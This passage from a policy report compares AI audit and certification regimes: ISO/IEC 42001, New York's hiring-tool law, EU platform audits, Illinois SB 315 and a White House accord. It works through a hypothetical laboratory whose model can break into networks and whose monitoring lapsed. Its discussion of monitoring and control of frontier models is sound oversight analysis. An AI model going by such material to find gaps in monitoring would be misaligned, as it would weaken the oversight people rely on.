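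*CEDAR-42001* suggests a more systematic remedy, which is to leave the auditor's finding on ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and add a separate assessment of the deployed system. The paper applies this method in hindsight to an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. The example is a useful illustration, but it does not show that the method would have prevented the accident.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

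No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 appears to exist yet. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report benefits after organisations adopted the standard, including resilience, reputation and customer trust. Reputation and trust can improve without any reduction in harm, as Terlaak and King's results suggest.

The findings on paper adoption and on who pays the auditor probably apply to AI as well, because they depend on companies' incentives rather than on a particular technology. The 20 per cent reduction in injuries is a less reliable guide. A warehouse changes slowly, so the forklift rules an auditor checked in March still matter in November, but an AI developer may have replaced its model twice by then. Workplace accidents are also common enough for a company to learn from them, so a modest fall in their number would not show that certification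 prevents the rare catastrophes that matter most for frontier models.

Better evidence would be hard to obtain. Researchers studying factories could use injury and pollution records that authorities collect from both certified and uncertified sites. Few such records exist for AI, and they would not include a shopper who gives up on a valid refund claim. The selection effect may also be strong, since the first AI companies to obtain certificates include some of the largest and best resourced.

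Suppose 10 per cent of AI companies have a serious incident each year and certification reduces this to 8 per cent, the same proportional effect as in the injury study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 3,200 certified companies and as many similar uncertified ones. They would need far fewer if they measured something that happens more often. For example, they could send the same 400 refund requests to each company's customer-service agent before certification and again a year later, and do the same with companies that never applied.

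## How audit-based regimes differ from standards

In an audit-based regime, a law or agreement requires that an outside party examine the developer and report its findings. The criteria for the examination may be detailed, vague or missing. A company that seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, chooses the standard first and then hires an auditor. The table compares certification with four audit-based regimes.

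| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | ISO and IEC; the company sets its own risk limits | The city prescribes a calculation but no pass mark | EU law, in broad terms | State law and the developer's own framework | The companies |
| Who examines | Certification body, usually accredited | Independent auditor | Independent auditing organisation | Independent third party | External auditor or evaluator |
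| Access | Records and staff within the scope | Data on who was selected | All relevant data and premises | Under rules in the Act | Not specified |
| When | Before certification, then yearly | No more than a year before use | At least yearly | Yearly from 2028 | No date for finishing |
| Who pays | The company | Employer or software vendor | The platform | The developer | The company |
| Who sees the result | The company; customers see the certificate | The public sees a summary | Regulators, then the public, with redactions | The Act has rules on publication | A committee of the company's board |
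| What follows from failure | No certificate | Nothing for a poor score; fines for having no audit | A plan to correct the problem, and possibly a fine | Possible fines for breaking the Act | No legal penalty |

A company can give up a certificate but cannot lawfully refuse an audit that a statute requires. In all five cases, however, the audited company or its supplier pays the auditor.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

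New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 144 of 800 women, the rates are 30 and 18 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.60. American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using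 the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

Unlike the formula, the law's scope is unclear. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its tool falls outside the law because a recruiter also reads the CVs.

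For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some had no automated hiring tool and others may have judged theirs exempt. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the researchers called the result "null compliance". The few published reports are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 has good reason to decide that its tool is exempt, since a published report could help an applicant's lawyer.

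In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

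These 17 cases are only possible violations, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a gap. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* after 16 interviews with auditors and other specialists. The law defined terms such as "independent auditor" so loosely that auditors, software vendors and employers decided among themselves what it meant in practice. A firm such as the one in Lyon could comply fully with Local Law 144 and still learn little about its product. If its report pools data from twenty employers, an overall ratio of 0.90 can hide a ratio of 0.60 at one of them.

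### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. These include risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. An outside organisation audits each company's compliance once a year.

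The auditor has much stronger rights than under Local Law 144. The platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

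For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need the detailed conclusions to distinguish a platform that fails one duty from one that fails twenty. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. Platforms must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it but may remove confidential passages.

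The weak point of these audits is their criteria, because the Act requires measures against systemic risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is hard to audit. The Commission's audit rules require the platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If a video platform aims to review 90 per cent of reports about self-harm within 24 hours, the auditor can easily check whether it met that target but has little basis for saying the target should have been 99 per cent.

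A negative audit opinion can lead to a fine only if the Commission investigates first. The fine can be up to 6 per cent of the platform's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. The audits give regulators and researchers a regular account of each platform's controls, but they have not replaced the regulator's own work.

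### Audits of frontier developers in US states

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of companies that develop frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most notable feature that SB 315 adds to the model of the California and New York laws. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit requirement means the state no longer relies solely on documents that developers write about themselves.

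Illinois's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts a year later. The duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, and each chooses its own auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

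Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $3 million in under three hours. Under the Digital Services Act's formula, the maximum penalty for the same company would be $600 million. The Illinois penalties are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, so deterrence depends largely on whether customers, investors and journalists read the published results.

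The audit also doesn't assess the most important question, which is whether a developer's safety practices are adequate for the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no current law requires them to be. An Illinois auditor can establish that a developer has a framework and follows it, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new, complementary laws with which California has begun regulating AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for the organisations that verify AI developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission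 to study how the state could license auditors, so a bill could follow in early 2027. The coalition is hopeful about these measures, but it also supported them, advising on the wording of the Illinois legislation and testifying for the Californian bills.

A developer that operates in all three states may therefore need a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit. Few firms have experience with this work, so the developer should ask candidate auditors now whether they intend to register.

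### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
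2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible and resembles the one banks and listed companies use for financial controls. The board committee matters most, because managers who run the controls can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

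The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

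Under this schedule, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will apply, and it writes those standards itself. The company could use that month to ask the auditor which of its draft rules are too vague to check, but it could also choose an auditor who will accept vague rules.

The White House statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", but under the accord the auditor assesses the company's controls. An auditor that monitors models day to day becomes part of those controls and can no longer judge them independently. Companies should keep monitoring and assessment separate in their contracts.

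Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and would gain from rules that favour established auditors. The criticism is still right, because nothing in the accord would stop a company from having its controls assessed by the consultants who designed them.

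### One laboratory under four regimes

Suppose a frontier laboratory tests whether its new model can break into 50 practice networks. Its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model succeeds on 5 or more. The laboratory publishes a score of 4 and releases the model. Four other things are true:

- With ten times the computing budget, the model would have broken into 11 networks.
- One of the year's 40 training runs went unmonitored for a weekend, which the framework forbids.
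- Managers raised the limit from 3 to 5 two weeks before the release.
- The model can exploit a flaw in equipment that controls power grids. Only the intelligence agencies know how many grids depend on that equipment.

The table shows what an outsider might learn if the laboratory declared its own conformity, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, underwent an audit like the one in Illinois, or let government specialists test the model.

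| Fact | Self-declaration | Certification | Mandated audit | Government examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 networks with a larger budget | No | No, because the auditors check records and do not repeat the test | Only if the auditor may run the model | Yes, if the testers use a large enough budget |
| Unmonitored weekend | Only if the laboratory admits it | Perhaps: a random sample of 5 runs has a 1 in 8 chance of including it | Probably, if the auditor compares computing records with monitoring logs | No, if the testers see only the model |
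| Change of limit | Yes, where a law such as California's makes the laboratory publish it | Yes, but the auditors mainly check that the right person approved it | Yes, and whether the laboratory followed its own procedure | No, unless the testers also read company records |
| Danger to power grids | No | No | No | Probably, though the finding may stay secret |

Mandated audits work best for checking what a laboratory did, while government tests work best for checking what its model can do. A laboratory could easily pass one and fail the other, so a good regime would include both. Self-declaration is still useful because it gives the auditor something to check. People can ask why the limit rose from 3 to 5 only because it was published.

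None of the four would automatically stop the release. The certification body could withhold a certificate, and Illinois could impose a fine. The federal government has the strongest practical influence. ARI reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. No published criteria governed those decisions, so the laboratory could not have known in advance what it had to do to satisfy the government.

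Government examiners can come under political pressure, even though they do not depend on the laboratory for fees. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing models were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration might prefer a mild report if it wants American companies to win the AI race, or a harsh one if it is in dispute with the company being tested. Publishing the test method and the date of each finding would make such interference easier to notice.

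### The case for settling standards first

Suppose two auditors both find that an AI laboratory's monitoring covers 92 per cent of training activity, but one considers this impressive and the other reckless. Without a criterion for how much coverage is enough, neither is wrong, and the laboratory has an incentive to hire the more favourable auditor next year.

Criteria also protect auditors who report unwelcome findings. Desai describes an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and a developer who then disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. An auditor can defend a finding much more easily by citing a clause that requires 99 per cent coverage than by saying that 92 per cent seems low.

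Price competition adds to the problem. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If a thorough audit takes 60 days and a superficial one takes 10, and both produce a report with the same title, most buyers will choose the cheaper one. Once a few large companies have accepted 10-day audits, a stricter standard will be harder to introduce.

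Standards alone are not enough. Local Law 144 had exact criteria for the calculation before the first audit, but it failed, mainly because employers could decide whether it applied to them and the city seldom checked.

### The case for starting audits first

The history of financial auditing suggests that good criteria often come out of practice. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $20 million of its assets, including goods supposedly held in warehouses. Its auditors had followed the custom of the time, which was to examine the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, and a committee drafting rules in 1930 would probably have made that custom the standard. In 1939, the American accounting profession made it normal procedure to observe a client's inventory and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them.

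AI auditors are at a similar stage. The case of the unmonitored weekend suggests a rule that auditors should compare computing records with monitoring logs. An auditor working in a laboratory would discover this rule within days, but a committee could take years to think of it. The American project to write a standard for frontier risk began only in June 2026, and ISO allows its committees 36 months to reach the approval stage.

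Waiting also leaves developers' own rules unchecked. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for regulation, and developers might call some of these changes improvements. But an outsider with access to the records could at least have established what changed, when, and who approved it.

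Much of the disagreement disappears when auditors' questions are divided into those that require a public standard and those that do not. An auditor can check whether a laboratory monitored every training run, as it promised, without a public standard, because the promise is the criterion. Judging whether a limit of 5 networks is strict enough does require one. Audits of the first kind can start now, but legislators should not present them as evidence that a model is safe. Legislators should also have auditors publish the points on which they lacked a criterion, which would give standards committees a list of what to write next.

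Illinois's system could work roughly this way, because its audit duty begins in 2028, which leaves time for the American standard to appear. The White House accord starts sooner but includes no plan to publish anything the auditors learn. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and at those meetings they could share the auditors' lists of gaps without revealing trade secrets.

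### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where the auditor states that it found nothing to suggest a problem, from reasonable assurance, where it states that the company's claim is right. Reasonable assurance requires much more evidence, and audits under the Digital Services Act must provide it.

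*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. At the highest, verification is continuous and would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a customer distinguish a favourable report based on two weeks of interviews from one based on six months of access to the model and its training records.

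One objection to audit levels is that the public will mistake them for safety grades. A dangerous model can receive an AAL-3 audit, just as a bankrupt company can receive a rigorous financial audit. Reports should therefore put the level next to the finding, as in "AAL-2: the laboratory did not follow its monitoring rule on one run in 40".

Access creates a more serious difficulty. Deeper examination may require an auditor to handle a model's weights or its unpublished vulnerabilities, and each additional person with access is another target for thieves. The laboratory can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its own premises and computers, but it then controls the equipment they use to test its claims. This matters at the highest level, AAL-4, where the auditor has to allow for the possibility that the laboratory is deceiving them. Nobody has yet shown how to provide both security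 and independent testing for a frontier model, so if a law required AAL-4 today, no auditor could provide it.

Audits also go out of date. Desai describes a joint offering from the company AIUC and the American accountants' institute, AICPA, that combines the accountants' usual examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are clearly better than yearly ones for a product that changes every month, but they cost more.

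### Accrediting the people who examine

Accreditation already covers the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and it could cover AI auditors too. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before an audit starts, and undergo independent reviews of their quality. ARI would go further and have the government approve every private auditor.

It is difficult to decide what to test evaluators on when they seek accreditation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. An accreditation body can check that an evaluator keeps good records and avoids conflicts of interest, but not yet whether the evaluator's test for deceptive behaviour works, because the field has no reference model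 with a known level of deception to compare the result with. Laboratories that test drinking water, by contrast, can check their methods on a sample with a known amount of lead.

Accreditation could also exclude capable evaluators. A large accounting firm can easily provide the manuals and insurance that an accreditation body expects, while a group of eight researchers who are very good at breaking models may have neither. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. It would make sense to accredit firms to audit records and research groups to attack models, and to require both for a mandated audit.

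California's register is quicker to set up than accreditation, and it lets the public see which auditors are operating. Until the working groups under SB 813 finish their standards, though, a listing does not give buyers proof of an auditor's skill.

There are also few auditors. ARI concludes that a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist, and wants the government to do the work first and hand it over gradually as approved private firms become available. This would settle who pays and give new auditors somewhere to train, but it would depend on a federal centre whose independence is in doubt.

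### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants that had to commission yearly pollution audits. Half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

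Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of pollution readings just below the legal limit. Under the new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Because the new system changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the change in payment contributed on its own. The result also depended on a fixed legal limit and on measurements that a second engineer could repeat. An AI regime could already adopt random assignment and a central fund, but it could repeat checks only for questions as definite as whether monitoring ran on a given date.

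The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, match them with developers and fund the system through industry fees. Because developers would not choose their auditors, they could no longer reward lenient ones with repeat contracts.

The fees would be opt-in, which is a weakness because developers who expect a good report have more reason to join than those who expect a bad one. Employers in New York likewise had more reason to publish their impact ratios if the ratios were good. A law could make the fee compulsory for every developer above a revenue threshold. The United States already uses compulsory fees to fund the board that oversees auditors of listed companies, although those companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

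Developers could reasonably object that an assigned auditor might know little about their technology, or might also work for a rival. The clearinghouse could offer each developer three qualified auditors and let the developer reject one for a stated reason. Rotation also takes time, because a new auditor needs weeks to learn how a laboratory works. A three-year term would limit these delays without letting the auditor and developer become too comfortable with each other.

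Political control is harder to deal with. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but its clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight. An administration could assign friendly auditors to companies it liked. Choosing from the list of qualified auditors by public lottery would make this much more difficult.

Even a perfectly independent auditor can do little without access to the evidence and the freedom to publish. A laboratory hiring an auditor under the accord can write both into the contract. The contract could give the auditor read access to all training, computing and monitoring records, the right to run its own tests on the model, and the right to report directly to the board committee. It could also require the laboratory to publish the auditor's summary unchanged within 60 days, except for security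 details the auditor agrees to remove, and to announce the reason if it dismisses the auditor early.
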